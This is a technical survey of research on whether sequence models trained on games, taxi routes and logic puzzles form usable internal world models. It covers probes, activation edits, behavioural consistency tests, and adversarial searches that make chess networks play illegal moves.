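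So the network broke a rule even though its activations encoded a board that forbade the move. A correct probe reading therefore doesn't guarantee that the next move will be legal. The network may still have used the board, but badly or late, or a strong habit from human games may have overridden it. Toshniwal and colleagues' chess network also made most of its mistakes by leaving its king open to capture, which takes some calculation to avoid even for a player who can see the board.

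Davis and colleagues' edits suggest the opposite, but they edited a different network and used a test that is rather easy to pass. Editing the middle layers of Balogh and Jelasity's networks would be the obvious way to settle the disagreement.

### Outside board games

Brodjian and colleagues also built a small continuous world in which two discs drift across a flat scene and the network receives each moment as a row of 128 pixels. A linear probe explained 87% of the variance in the discs' positions and velocities. But using the probe's directions to move a disc had almost no useful effect on the predicted picture. Those edits scored −0.10 and −0.16, while edits made with the inverse map scored +0.59.

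Their explanation is that the network never forms a single representation of where the discs are. It seems to shift the last few pictures along and gradually build the next one, and the inverse map succeeds by writing in a rough version of that next picture. If so, the network models no more of the world than its task requires, which isn't much when the camera is fixed.

They then rendered each picture from a different viewpoint, which the network received only after it had fixed its representation, so it couldn't rely on an incomplete one. With a coarser picture of eight pixels, this raised the score of linear edits from +0.21 to +0.55, and of gradient edits from −0.07 to +0.42.

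A robot policy trained with one fixed camera may resemble the first of these networks more than it resembles Othello-GPT. It could act well and yield accurate probes, yet have no internal object position that an experimenter can change. The test is also harder to run on a robot policy, because it requires working out which actions would be permitted in the altered state. A short program can do this for Othello, but a cup moved ten centimetres to the left requires a simulator, and the result then depends on how accurate the simulator's physics is.

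## Testing whether a policy treats the same state the same way

Probes and interventions require access to a network's activations. Vafa and colleagues devised two tests that need only the policy's next-action probabilities and a correct automaton of the environment. The compression test checks whether the policy allows the same continuations after two histories that end in the same state. The distinction test uses two histories that end in different states and checks whether the continuations the policy allows differ where the environment's do.

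### From probabilities to a score

A policy *accepts* a continuation if it gives every action in it a probability above a threshold $\epsilon$, usually 0.01.

Suppose histories $h_1$ and $h_2$ lead to states $q_1$ and $q_2$. The Myhill-Nerode boundary $B(q_1,q_2)$ contains the shortest continuations that are legal from $q_1$ but not from $q_2$. The policy has a boundary of its own, $B_m(h_1,h_2)$, which contains the shortest continuations that it accepts after $h_1$ but not after $h_2$. With $C$ for the legal sequences and $C_m$ for the accepted ones,

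$$\text{recall}=\frac{|B(q_1,q_2)\cap (C_m(h_1)\setminus C_m(h_2))|}{|B(q_1,q_2)|},$$

$$\text{precision}=\frac{|B_m(h_1,h_2)\cap (C(q_1)\setminus C(q_2))|}{|B_m(h_1,h_2)|}.$$

The distinction test measures recall, the share of real differences between the states that the policy's behaviour reflects, and precision, the share of differences in the policy's behaviour that are real. If the two histories lead to the same state, there are no real differences, so recall is undefined and a single difference in the policy's behaviour reduces precision to 0. The compression test measures this precision, which is defined as 1 when the policy's boundary is empty.

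For taxi routes, the compression test works like this:

1. Draw a state at random. Here a state is the taxi's current intersection together with its destination.
2. From that intersection, walk backwards at random twice, for the same number of moves. This gives two histories of equal length that end in the same state.
3. Sample 30 complete continuations from the policy after the first history, using only actions above the threshold.
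4. Check every action in those continuations after the second history. The pair fails if the policy gives any of them a probability below the threshold.
5. Average the results over many pairs and states.

Thirty continuations may miss a disagreement, so the score is an upper bound. The test is still strict. If each continuation has 50 moves, a pair has to pass 1,500 checks, and a policy would fail half of all pairs if each check independently had about a 1 in 2,000 chance of failing.

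For the distinction test, Vafa and colleagues drew 1,000 pairs of different states. They found the true boundary by listing every continuation up to five moves long, and estimated the policy's boundary from 30 samples.

A policy can pass the compression test and fail the distinction test. The Connect-4 guesser gives every column the same probability whatever moves have been played, so it never treats two histories differently. It therefore has perfect compression but a distinction recall of 0.

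### A four-move game by hand

On a Connect-4 board with two columns and two rows, each column holds two discs and the game lasts four moves. One possible policy uses only the last two moves. If both went into the same column, it treats that column as full. Otherwise it gives each column a probability of one half.

The histories 1, 2 and 2, 1 both leave one disc in each column. After either history, the policy accepts both columns, and both are legal, so a test of single moves detects no error. Another disc in column 1 fills it. The policy still accepts column 1 after 1, 2, 1, because the last two moves went into different columns, but rejects it after 2, 1, 1. It therefore accepts the continuation 1, 1 after the first history but not after the second. The game allows the same continuations after both histories, so the pair scores 0 for compression.

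The distinction test compares the history 1, 2 with the history 1, 1, which fills column 1 and leaves column 2 empty. The true boundary consists of two continuations that are legal after 1, 2 but not after 1, 1. One is to play column 1 immediately, and the other is to play column 2 and then column 1. The policy correctly treats column 1 as illegal straight after 1, 1. But after 1, 1, 2 its output no longer reflects that column 1 is full, so it treats the longer continuation as legal after both histories. Its recall is one half because it recovers only one of the two continuations. Its precision is 1 because the only difference it makes between the histories is a real one.

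### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues turned Manhattan into a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. With every possible destination, this gives about 21 million states.

There were three kinds of training route. The 2.9 million shortest routes connect the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides in early 2014. The 31 million "noisy" shortest routes were found again after streets were randomly lengthened to imitate traffic, using 50 different versions of the traffic. The 91 million random walks start anywhere and take random legal turns. Of the two sizes of network, the one with 89 million parameters did better on the shortest routes, and the one with 1.5 billion did better on the other two sets.

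The networks are good at their task. On new pairs of origins and destinations, the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time. The table gives its other scores and those of the other networks. The location column shows how accurately a linear probe identifies the current intersection.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Location | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
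|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three trained networks have almost perfect scores in the first two columns. But when two histories end at the same place, the network trained on random walks treats them differently half the time, and the other two networks nearly always do. The network trained on shortest routes made this error more often at intersections with more two-way streets.

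The low distinction scores are harder to interpret than the low compression scores, because a network trained only on short routes could score badly for rejecting bad routes even if it never confuses two places. At an intersection with streets leading north and south, a navigator with a perfect map who only ever takes the shortest route goes north if the destination is north and south if the destination is south. Both turns are legal in both states, so this difference in behaviour lowers its precision. Its recall is also poor, because most of the legal continuations on the true boundary lead away from the destination and it would never accept them.

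Confusion between states may also contribute. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports that sequence models tend to group together different states that have the same legal next moves. In Othello, for example, two different boards can have the same legal moves, and a network may recover only enough of the board to work out those moves. Such a network would do well on tests of legality but poorly on tests of whether it can tell different states apart.

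Neither explanation accounts as easily for the low compression scores. The perfect navigator would pass the compression test, since its next turn depends only on its location and destination. However, the histories in the test are random walks, which are unlike anything in the two sets of shortest routes.

### Why varied routes help

The amount of data is unlikely to explain the advantage of the network trained on random walks, even though that network had more routes than the others. The network trained on noisy shortest routes has the same architecture and 1.5 billion parameters, and it scored far worse despite processing almost twice as many tokens in total. It went through its 1.7 billion tokens five times, while the network trained on random walks went through its 4.7 billion tokens once.

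Variety probably helps in two ways. First, random walks include turns that no sensible driver would take and approach each intersection from every direction, so the network gets evidence about streets that shortest routes seldom use. Second, a network can often predict the next turn on a shortest route from the destination and the last few turns, but on a random walk it needs information about which streets leave the current intersection.

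Some of the advantage also comes from the match between the training data and the tests' definition of success. Random walks give a substantial probability to almost every legal turn, and a network scores higher on both tests if it accepts every legal turn.

Even a varied training set does not directly train an ordinary transformer to represent equivalent histories in the same way, because the transformer can reread the whole history at every move. To encourage this, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained a network to predict the next action and also to predict its own next activations from its current activations and that action. They prove that if the network does both perfectly, its current activations must contain everything in the history that helps to predict the future.

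Teoh and colleagues' network scored 0.71 for compression on the random-walk data, and an ordinary network with the same training scored 0.65. Both figures are well above the original 0.50, but Teoh and colleagues tested only destinations within 50 moves. When Beckmann and colleagues ran the original test on the same networks, the scores fell to 0.56 and 0.52. The new objective may help a little, and the rest of the apparent progress seems to come from the easier test.

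### Drawing the map that the routes imply

To see what these failures look like, Vafa and colleagues drew a map from each network's routes. They sampled 6,400 routes between random pairs of intersections. Their algorithm followed each route turn by turn and drew the real street whenever the turn was legal. For an illegal turn, it added a false street in the stated direction, choosing the endpoint that made the most of the following turns legal. It kept the intersections in their real places and allowed at most four streets out of each. In the main version, false streets could be at most half a mile long.

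The map for the random-walk network has many false streets. Some cross over other streets or leave an intersection in one direction and end up in another. For example, one street labelled north-west runs east. Although the algorithm could invent streets, it could not fit 1,987 of the 6,400 routes.

A few scattered mistakes in otherwise correct routes might also produce a strange map. As a control, Vafa and colleagues took correct routes, changed the label of one random turn in 20% of them to match the share of the network's routes that were invalid, and drew the map again. This map was much closer to the real one. Some of the network's invalid routes failed only because they didn't reach the destination, so the control probably contained more routes with a false turn than the network's set did. That makes the difference between the maps more striking.

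The control rules out isolated errors, but not runs of errors. A driver who has a perfect map but is wrong about his location will try to take several streets that don't exist where he really is. The algorithm would draw all of them as false streets, although his map contains none of them. So the drawing summarises the network's errors well, but it may not depict anything inside the network.

### Detours

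An incoherent map might not matter if the network's routes are good. Vafa and colleagues therefore tested the networks on a task similar to the one the networks had learned. While a network was giving directions, they replaced some of its turns with other legal turns, always leaving enough moves to reach the destination. The table gives the share of valid routes when the replacement turns were chosen at random.

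| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

In an adversarial version, the replacement was the legal turn the network ranked lowest. The random-walk network completed 93% of routes at a detour rate of 50%, and 51% at a rate of 75%.

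The 1% column is the most informative for the other two networks. The shortest routes average about 38 turns, so at a 1% detour rate about $0.99^{38}\approx 68\%$ of routes have no detour. The network trained on shortest routes completed 66% of routes with adversarial detours, which is about what it would score if every detour led to failure. It gives nearly perfect directions while the driver follows them but can hardly help after a wrong turn.

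The detour results rank the random-walk network far above the others, as the compression and distinction scores do. This agreement is some evidence that the tests measure something useful, although it comes from only three networks. Detours also create routes unlike any in the shortest-route data, so a network could fail because the history is unfamiliar rather than because its map is wrong. Both kinds of failure are equally serious for someone relying on the directions.

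### Othello from champions and from random play

Vafa and colleagues applied the same tests to Li and colleagues' two copies of Othello-GPT, one trained on championship games and the other on synthetic games. To find pairs of histories for the compression test, they simulated 1,000 random games and looked for boards that appeared in at least two games. Most of these boards come from the opening, because random games soon diverge, but the continuations run to the end of the game.

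| Training games | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid games, 1% detours | Valid games, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| Synthetic | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The detour columns show results for random detours. When half of each network's moves were replaced, the synthetic network still produced valid games 99% of the time, compared with 1% for the championship network.

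Vafa and colleagues are only partly right that existing tests do not reveal this contrast because both networks do well on them. In the original experiment, the championship network's top choice was illegal about 500 times as often as the other network's. The new tests make the difference much harder to overlook, and the detours show how it affects a whole game.

The two networks' training sets differed in size as well as variety, with the synthetic set more than a hundred times larger. A network that imitates champions, like the one trained on shortest routes, will reject legal continuations that the distinction test requires it to accept.

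For human games, even the compression test can penalise correct prediction. Two move orders that reach the same board may give different evidence about the players, such as their skill, and Karvonen's chess network did encode White's skill. Suppose a weak move has a probability of 1.2% after an opening typical of beginners and 0.8% after one typical of experts. A perfect predictor of human play would put the move above the 0.01 threshold in the first case and below it in the second, and the test would penalise the difference. A compression score of zero is too low to be easily explained this way, but perfect compression is still the wrong target for a policy trained on human behaviour.

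### Seating puzzles

A finite automaton can also describe some problems given to language models. Vafa and colleagues used puzzles in which three people sit in three seats, and the model receives statements such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1". The state is the set of seating arrangements that the statements so far allow. A new statement is legal if it is true in at least one of those arrangements.

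For example, one prompt might put A in seat 1 and B in seat 2, and another B in seat 2 and C in seat 3. Both leave the same arrangement as the only possibility, so any further statement must be possible after both or after neither. The compression test used five further statements for each pair of prompts, and a pair failed if the model's answers differed on any of them.

All eight models, current in 2024, solved at least 77% of puzzles in which the statements fixed everyone's seat. GPT-4 solved all of them but scored only 0.21 for compression and 0.56 for distinction recall. Compression scores ranged from 0.08 for Llama-2 70B to 0.53 for Qwen 1.5 110B, and no model scored above 0.57 for distinction recall.

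These scores exaggerate how often the models were inconsistent, because a pair passes only if all five answers match. If the five checks were independent, a score of 0.21 would mean that GPT-4's two answers agreed about 73% of the time on each check, which is still poor for a puzzle with six possible arrangements. The two tasks also differ, since a model may work out a complete arrangement but have trouble judging what an incomplete description leaves open. The results show that success on the first task did not guarantee consistency on the second in 2024, but they don't measure how consistent current models are.

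### How much depends on the threshold

The theory doesn't specify a value for the threshold $\epsilon$. A high threshold rejects legal actions to which the policy assigns low probability, while a low one accepts illegal actions to which it assigns a little probability. Vafa and colleagues repeated the Manhattan tests at four thresholds on a smaller sample, with these results for the random-walk network.

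| Threshold | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

At the lowest threshold, the network accepts almost any turn after any history, so its compression is nearly perfect but it distinguishes very little. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network fails at every threshold, which is correct if passing means a perfect score on all three measures. But the same network scores 0.79, 1.00 and 0.97 at one threshold and 0.46, 1.00 and 1.00 at another, and the first result seems much closer to a coherent model. Many of its failures at the 0.01 threshold must involve turns that it gives a small probability after both histories, just above the threshold after one and below it after the other.

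Changing the threshold affects the networks' scores more than their ranking. At 0.0001, the network trained on shortest routes still scores only 0.36, 0.29 and 0.29, and it does not score well at any other threshold. Vafa and colleagues also tested a different rule, which accepts the smallest set of turns whose probabilities add up to 99.9%. The random-walk network then scored 0.73 for compression and 1.00 on both distinction measures, and the others again did far worse. Anyone who uses these tests should therefore report results for a range of thresholds and treat a single compression score with caution.

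### Worlds that are not finite automata

Both tests need an exact rule that determines when two histories have reached the same state and which continuations are legal. A street map or the rules of a game provide one. Vafa and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it covers only finite automata, though they expect the basic ideas to extend to richer worlds.

Two histories of a robot arm never end in exactly the same physical state, but an experimenter with a simulator could place the arm and the objects in one chosen position, give the policy two different records of how they got there, and compare the movements it proposes. The experimenter would have to decide how much two movements can differ before they count as a disagreement, which is another form of the threshold problem. The test would be trivial for a policy that receives only the current camera image, because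 its input would be the same both times. It is useful for policies that remember earlier images or actions, especially when an object is out of sight and only the history shows where it is.

Even in Manhattan, where the state is known exactly, a network may fail a test for either of two reasons. Its map may be incoherent, with streets that don't exist or no stable representation of some intersections. Or it may have a sound map but use it badly, for instance by losing track of its position on a long or unusual route. Either fault can make the network continue differently after equivalent histories, put false streets in the reconstructed map, and cause failures after a detour, so it may be impossible to tell which fault is responsible from the policy's choices alone.

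## Telling a wrong map from a map badly used

In September 2026, Beckmann and colleagues tried to determine which fault was responsible by examining the activations of the 48-layer Manhattan network trained on random walks. This network's routes had produced the drawing with so many false streets. The researchers found an accurate street map inside it and traced most of its illegal turns to failures to track the taxi's location.

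### Locations and streets

To find how the network represents an intersection $v$, they averaged its activations over many visits to $v$ and subtracted the average over all locations:

$$u_v=c_v-\bar c.$$

This gives each intersection a direction in the network's 1,600-dimensional activations. The readout locates the taxi on a new ride by finding the intersection whose average $c_v$ is closest to the current activations. At layer 18, it was correct on at least 90% of visits for 99.6% of intersections, and on 78% of visits for the worst one. Because the readout consists only of averages, it is less able than a trained probe to compute the location itself.

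They then edited the location. Suppose the taxi is at X, one move west of its destination, and another intersection, T, is one move north of it. The network should go east from X but south from T. The edit subtracts $1.5u_X$ from the activations at layer 11 and adds $1.5u_T$. On the 200 scenes used to tune it, the edit produced the right move for T 93% of the time, compared with 0% without an edit and 8% with the directions of random intersections. The full test used 24,877 scenes. For 94.0% of the 4,202 intersections that allowed such a test, the edit worked in more than half of the intersection's scenes.

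A map also needs streets, which Beckmann and colleagues tested for by steering the network. They replaced the activations at the start of a ride with averages over many rides, so that no particular route could influence the result. They then added the direction for one intersection, gave the network a move, and measured which intersection's direction grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first among 4,516 candidates for 76.6% of streets, and in the top five for 93.3%. This is evidence that a network models how an action changes the state, a claim the Othello edits left open.

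In a second test, linear probes predicted where each legal move would lead, including moves the taxi didn't make. They were right 89.2% of the time at intersections excluded from their training. Geography may explain part of this success. The intersection directions encode latitude and longitude almost perfectly, so a probe could learn that going north shifts the location slightly and pick the nearest candidate. The steering test avoids this problem because the network itself produces the next location. But it can miss streets that a network does represent, since two smaller networks that navigate better did much worse on it.

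### Tracking the taxi and heading for the destination

The network appears to carry the taxi's location forward from move to move. When Beckmann and colleagues removed location information from the activations for all earlier moves, the accuracy of the location readout fell from 99.8% to 14.8% on rides of about 30 moves. Keeping the six most recent locations brought it back to 91.7%. Removing information about the taxi's earlier turns, while leaving its past locations intact, had little effect. A network that rebuilt the location from the list of turns should have shown the opposite pattern.

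The network chooses among legal turns using what the paper calls a goal compass, a plane in the space of its activations. To find the plane, the paper sorts moments from training rides into 16 groups by the direction of the destination and averages the activations in each group. One axis is the sum of these averages, each multiplied by the cosine of its group's direction, and the other is the same sum with sines.

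The angle of the activations in this plane predicts the direction of the destination on new rides, with a median error of 18°. Setting the angle by hand makes the taxi travel in the chosen direction.

Removing the compass barely affects legality but makes the network much worse at navigating. On trips of 18 to 32 moves, the share of rides that reached the destination fell from 94% to 23%, while more than 99% of turns remained legal. A legality score would therefore not reveal that the network had lost its compass.

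Another edit made the taxi's routes more direct. The network learned from wandering routes, and its own successful routes were 3.7 times as long as the shortest possible. Subtracting a single direction from the activations reduced this to 1.3 times, although slightly fewer rides reached their destination. The network can therefore find fairly direct routes even though it normally wanders.

### How a good map produces illegal turns

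The network's 4,516 intersection directions can't all be at right angles in a space of 1,600 dimensions, and about 90% of their variance lies in only 244 dimensions. Storing more features than there are dimensions to keep them separate is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Olah and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in small artificial networks. It causes interference, because activity along one direction also produces a signal along others that overlap with it.

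How easily this leads to a mistake depends on the strength of the location signal, $w$, which is the amount of activity along the true intersection's direction. Let $c$ be the cosine between this direction and that of a wrong intersection, and let $\sigma$ be the typical size of the noise along any one direction. The true intersection scores $w$ and the wrong one $cw$, plus noise. If the noise is equally strong in all directions, the gap between them, in standard deviations of the noise that could close it, is

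$$\frac{w(1-c)}{\sigma\sqrt{2(1-c)}}=\frac{w}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{1-c}{2}}.$$

For an intersection's nearest neighbour, $c$ averages 0.67. Beckmann and colleagues repaired weak signals by raising them to 509. With $\sigma=56$, which is typical of mild errors, a signal of 509 gives a gap of 3.7 standard deviations, and the neighbour wins about once in 9,000 moves. At 244, the median before one type of illegal turn, the gap is 1.8 standard deviations and the neighbour wins about once in 26 moves. The real noise is not equally strong in all directions, so these figures only illustrate how quickly the risk grows as the signal weakens.

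The signal usually gets stronger as a ride goes on, but it is weaker when the destination is far away. Noise also grows with the length of the ride. The signal drops sharply when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go. These moments make up 0.1% of all moments in ordinary rides. In the stress test, where the network generates rides between random pairs of intersections, they make up 5.4% of moments but account for 57.4% of illegal turns, so an illegal turn is about 24 times as likely at these moments as at others. It is unclear why distance weakens the signal. Changing only the stated destination from a near one to a far one weakened it in 87% of cases, so the network seems to have learned to make this adjustment.

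Overlapping directions explain only part of the failures. Beckmann and colleagues sorted 1,681 illegal turns by the activations just before them. In 25% of cases, the most active intersection was a wrong one with a fairly similar direction. In 24%, the true intersection was still the most active, but activity for other intersections promoted an illegal turn. In 29%, the signal was so weak that the strongest competing intersection had almost nothing in common with the true one. These errors look more like a general loss of location than confusion between similar places. Another 16% occurred when activity that promotes ending the ride was also present, and nearly all the rest were unlikely random draws. In the detour test, general loss of location accounted for 49% of illegal turns.

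Interventions support this account. Removing the noise just before an illegal turn, while keeping the true location signal, cut the probability of illegal turns by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure. In rides where the network had the right location, weakening the signal and adding noise made it choose illegal turns.

### Location errors that a legality test misses

Many location errors do no immediate harm because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions. Beckmann and colleagues call this affordance packing, an affordance being an action that a place allows. When they grouped the intersections into the 104 legal sets, 91% had directions closer to their own group's average than to any other's. (Each average included the intersection itself, which makes this slightly easier.)

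Suppose the taxi is at an intersection that permits north and east, but the network's most active direction belongs to another intersection that also permits north and east. Either turn will be legal. The network can then use the taxi's earlier locations to correct the mistake, and on the stress test it did so within five moves about two-thirds of the time.

In the stress test, the most active intersection was the wrong one at 1.52% of steps, but only 8.5% of rides contained an illegal turn. If rides averaged 60 moves, the network had the wrong location about ten times for every illegal turn. A legality test misses most of these errors because the network is most likely to confuse intersections that permit the same turns.

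The order of learning also shows how little a network needs to learn to choose legal actions. Beckmann and colleagues trained a smaller network on random walks for 300,000 updates and examined it during training. After 1,500 updates, the average activations for an intersection gave its exact set of legal actions in 87% of cases, but the location readout was reliable for only 9% of intersections. After 5,000 updates, the figures were 99% and 40%. The network apparently learned to identify the kind of intersection it was at before it learned to identify the specific intersection.

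### What the compression test was measuring

Vafa and colleagues interpreted low compression as a failure to recognise that two routes had reached the same place. But in all 146 pairs of routes that Beckmann and colleagues inspected, including the 94 that failed the test, the readout gave the correct shared intersection at the end of both routes. The failures arose later, in the long continuations that the test generates from that intersection.

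To check this, they kept the same pairs of 12-move routes and changed only the destination. Compression was 0.983 when the destination was one to four moves away and 0.167 when it was at least 61 moves away, although both routes still ended at the correct intersection according to the readout.

Longer continuations can't explain the whole fall in compression, although they do give a pair more chances to fail. Compression fell from 0.700 for destinations 31 to 45 moves away to 0.167 for the farthest ones, even though continuations were about as long in both groups (medians of 83 and 85 moves). Illegal turns rose from 1.2 to 9.2 per thousand moves over the same range.

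A network can also score well on compression by making the same mistakes after both routes. After 200 updates, the smaller network scored 0.404, even though only 1.8% of its stress-test rides avoided illegal turns. Its compression score at that stage was no evidence that it had learned the streets.

### Supplying the correct location

If the map is sound and the location signal is the weak point, strengthening the signal should improve the results on all three tests. Beckmann and colleagues added the direction for the true intersection to the activations at layer 11 after every move. The last column gives the share of the original failures that this removed.

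| Test | Before | After | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress-test rides without an illegal turn | 91.5% | 97.3% | 68% |
| Detour rides completed | 63.1% | 71.9% | 24% |
| Compression | 0.524 | 0.691 | 35% |

The detour test replaces 75% of the network's choices with the legal turn that it ranks lowest.

The improvement after the edit shows that the network can use a correct location when it has one, which would be hard to explain if its map were badly wrong. It doesn't show that the network represented its location correctly before the edit, because the edit supplies a fact that the network may have lost.

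But most of the detour failures remain even when the network receives the correct location after every move. It still fails on 28% of detour rides and about 31% of compression pairs. Some of these failures have another cause. In a larger run of the detour test without the repair, about 11% of rides ended because the network stopped somewhere other than the destination. Others may remain because the repair works at one layer and one strength, and leaves the noise in place. A better repair might remove more of them, so the table doesn't show how many failures are due to localization, or rule out errors in the map as a cause of the rest.

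### The networks trained on shortest routes

The result for the random-walk network does not hold for the networks trained on shortest routes, although their next turns are almost always legal too. The table compares Beckmann and colleagues' measurements across networks. "Located" is the share of intersections that the readout correctly identifies on at least 90% of visits. "Edits" is the share of intersections for which editing the location works in more than half the scenes. "Streets" is the accuracy of the probes for the next intersection, and "compass" is the median error when the taxi follows an imposed direction.

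| Training routes | Located | Edits | Streets | Compass | Stress rides without illegal turns | Detour rides completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 12.7% | 14.9% | 23.5% | 25.8° | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| Noisy shortest | 17.1% | 16.9% | 12.2% | 23.2° | 74.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 94.0% | 89.2% | 18.1° | 91.5% | 63.1% |
| Random walks, smaller network | 99.7% | 88.5% | 81.9% | 17.3° | 96.7% | 77.5% |
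| Random walks, smaller network that also predicts its own activations | 99.9% | 87.1% | 94.8% | 17.6° | 97.3% | 78.5% |

The shortest-route network tracks direction fairly well but shows little sign of having a usable map. Direction and the regularities of shortest routes may be enough for it to choose legal turns on familiar trips. This would also explain why it fails so badly after a detour.

The 12.7% figure understates how much location information this network has. Vafa and colleagues' linear probe had located the taxi correctly 91% of the time, and in the reanalysis a trained probe reached 92.3%, compared with 53.9% for the readout based on averages. This network may well represent location by the criterion of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, which is whether a simple function can recover the state from the activations. There is much less evidence that the network uses such a representation.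 Edits along the probe's directions produced the intended move in only 20.5% of scenes, and edits based on averages did so in 35.5%, both far below the rates for the random-walk networks.

Training data seems to matter most, as in the behavioural tests, because the noisy-route network has a far worse map than the large random-walk network with the same architecture. Among the networks trained on random walks, better navigation doesn't require a better map. The two smaller ones, from Teoh and colleagues, complete more detours than the large one, although their maps are only about as good as its map. They lose the taxi's location less often, at 0.56% and 0.24% of steps in the stress test, compared with 1.52% for the large one. But they also went through the training data six times instead of once, so their size may not be the reason.

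### What survives of the original conclusion

The reanalysis undermines the claim that bad routes reveal a bad internal map, at least for the random-walk network. That network had an accurate map but made errors about where the taxi was, and the drawing that Vafa and colleagues made from its routes combined the two. Their control had not ruled this out.

Their measurements, however, are still valid, and so is part of their conclusion. The random-walk network still fails to meet their definition of recovery because it generates illegal sequences. The new evidence also mostly supports their view of the networks trained on shortest routes. They don't seem to have published a reply as of early October 2026, so the new interpretation rests mainly on one team's analysis.

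Under heavy detours, the random-walk network still fails on more than a third of rides and the shortest-route network fails on all of them, so the diagnosis doesn't help passengers. It does help someone who wants to predict or fix the failures. The random-walk network made about one illegal turn in 17,000 moves when the destination was at most four moves away, compared with one in 109 when it was more than 60 moves away, so it should be much safer on short trips. Beckmann and colleagues suggest that training it on long rides with distant destinations might improve it. The shortest-route network probably needs training on more varied routes to learn a usable map.

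### A diagnostic sequence

The same approach can help to diagnose other policies that act illegally or fail at a task:

1. **Decode the position just before the failure.** Accuracy averaged over ordinary histories can hide errors at the moments that matter. If the readout fails, try another kind before concluding that the position is missing, as the shortest-route network shows.
2. **Edit the position.** Replace it with another one that calls for a different action, and compare the result with a random edit of the same size. If only the position edit produces the new action, the policy uses the position. Test the transitions as well, by giving the policy an action and checking which position it represents next.
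3. **Strengthen the true position.** Keep the history and the task the same, and add the correct position after every action. To find out whether interference contributes, clear the competing activity in a separate run.
4. **See which failures disappear.** Those that do were probably failures to track the position. If the policy still acts illegally, its map may be wrong or it may use the map badly, and only further edits can separate these. If its actions are legal but it misses the goal, examine how it represents the goal and decides when to stop.

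This is easiest in a world like Manhattan, where the experimenter knows the true position after every move and can average over many visits to the same place. For a robot, the experimenter would instead have to decode and edit measurable quantities, such as a cup's position.

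## Searching for histories and tasks that break the policy

Tests on randomly drawn histories mostly find common failures. The Manhattan network made most of its stress-test errors in situations that account for only 0.1% of moments in ordinary rides, so testing on ordinary rides alone would have revealed few of them. Testers can also search for histories that make a policy fail, or give the policy a new task that depends on the state and see whether its earlier training helps.

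### Five opponents for a chess network

Balogh and Jelasity designed a search for counterexamples to soundness, the property of acting legally after every legal history that allows it. The network plays Black and always makes its top-ranked move. White may make only legal moves and succeeds if Black's reply breaks the rules. Balogh and Jelasity compared five ways of choosing White's moves:

- **Illegal-move oracle.** White tries out each legal move, finds the network's most probable illegal reply to it, and plays the move for which that probability is highest.
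- **Board-state oracle.** White plays the move after which a probe misreads the board most badly.
- **Adversarial detours.** White plays the legal move that the network considers least likely, as in the detour test for taxi routes.
- **Random moves.** White ignores the network.
- **The network's own moves.** White plays the legal move that the network ranks highest, which helps the network more than it attacks it.

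Even the illegal-move oracle can miss an error that is one move away. Suppose that after move A the network assigns probability 0.7 to a legal reply and 0.3 to an illegal one, while after move B it assigns 0.2 to an illegal reply and 0.1 to each of eight legal ones. The oracle plays A because 0.3 is more than 0.2, and the network plays its most probable reply, which is legal. If the oracle had played B, the most probable reply would have been illegal.

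### Almost always legal, and easy to break

Balogh and Jelasity attacked 24 chess networks, each with 86 million parameters. They trained four networks on each of six sets of games: 500,000, two million and ten million random games, 500,000 high-quality games, eight million games by the chess engine Stockfish, and 16 million human games from Lichess. For each set, they trained one network to predict the next move and one to spread its probability evenly over the legal moves. They trained the other two on the same two targets, but also to output the board position. The twelve networks trained on the largest sets made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time in unseen games.

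Each opponent played 1,000 games against each network, starting from different ten-move openings taken from the network's training data. The table gives the percentage of games in which each of two next-move networks failed. In the last column, 60 random legal moves, 30 by each player, replaced the ten-move opening.

| How White chooses its moves | Trained on 10 million random games | Trained on human games | Trained on human games, random opening |
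|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal-move oracle | 97.2 | about 38 | 86.4 |
| Random moves | 67.3 | 10.7 | 49.5 |
| Adversarial detours | 51.6 | about 7 | 37.4 |
| Board-state oracle | 54.1 | about 6 | 24.5 |
| The network's own moves | 17.2 | 28.7 | 35.1 |

In ordinary test games, 99.86% of the first network's moves were legal. Its games against the illegal-move oracle lasted about 51 moves after the opening, and the network made about 26 of them. If its errors had occurred at random at the ordinary rate, about 4% of these games would have contained one, but the oracle caused an error in 97.2% of them.

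These figures also count games in which the network wrongly predicted that the game was over. Under the strongest attack, the network trained on random games made an illegal move in 44.5% of games and wrongly predicted an ending in 50.2%. These predictions are mistakes for this network because its training games ended only when the rules required it.

The evidence is less clear for the network trained on human games. It did surprisingly poorly even when its opponent played the moves the network itself preferred, but most of its failures were not illegal moves. It made an illegal move in only 3.0% of games and announced a false ending in 21.2%. About 70% of the games it was trained on ended early, usually because someone resigned or the players agreed to a draw, so it may often have been predicting, correctly, that a human would give up.

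### Why training on human games looked safer

The network trained on human games seems much harder to break than the one trained on random games when play starts from familiar openings. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that this was only because it stayed close to its training data. Human players choose sensible moves, so the network gives high probability to only a few moves in each position, and its games tend to resemble those it was trained on.

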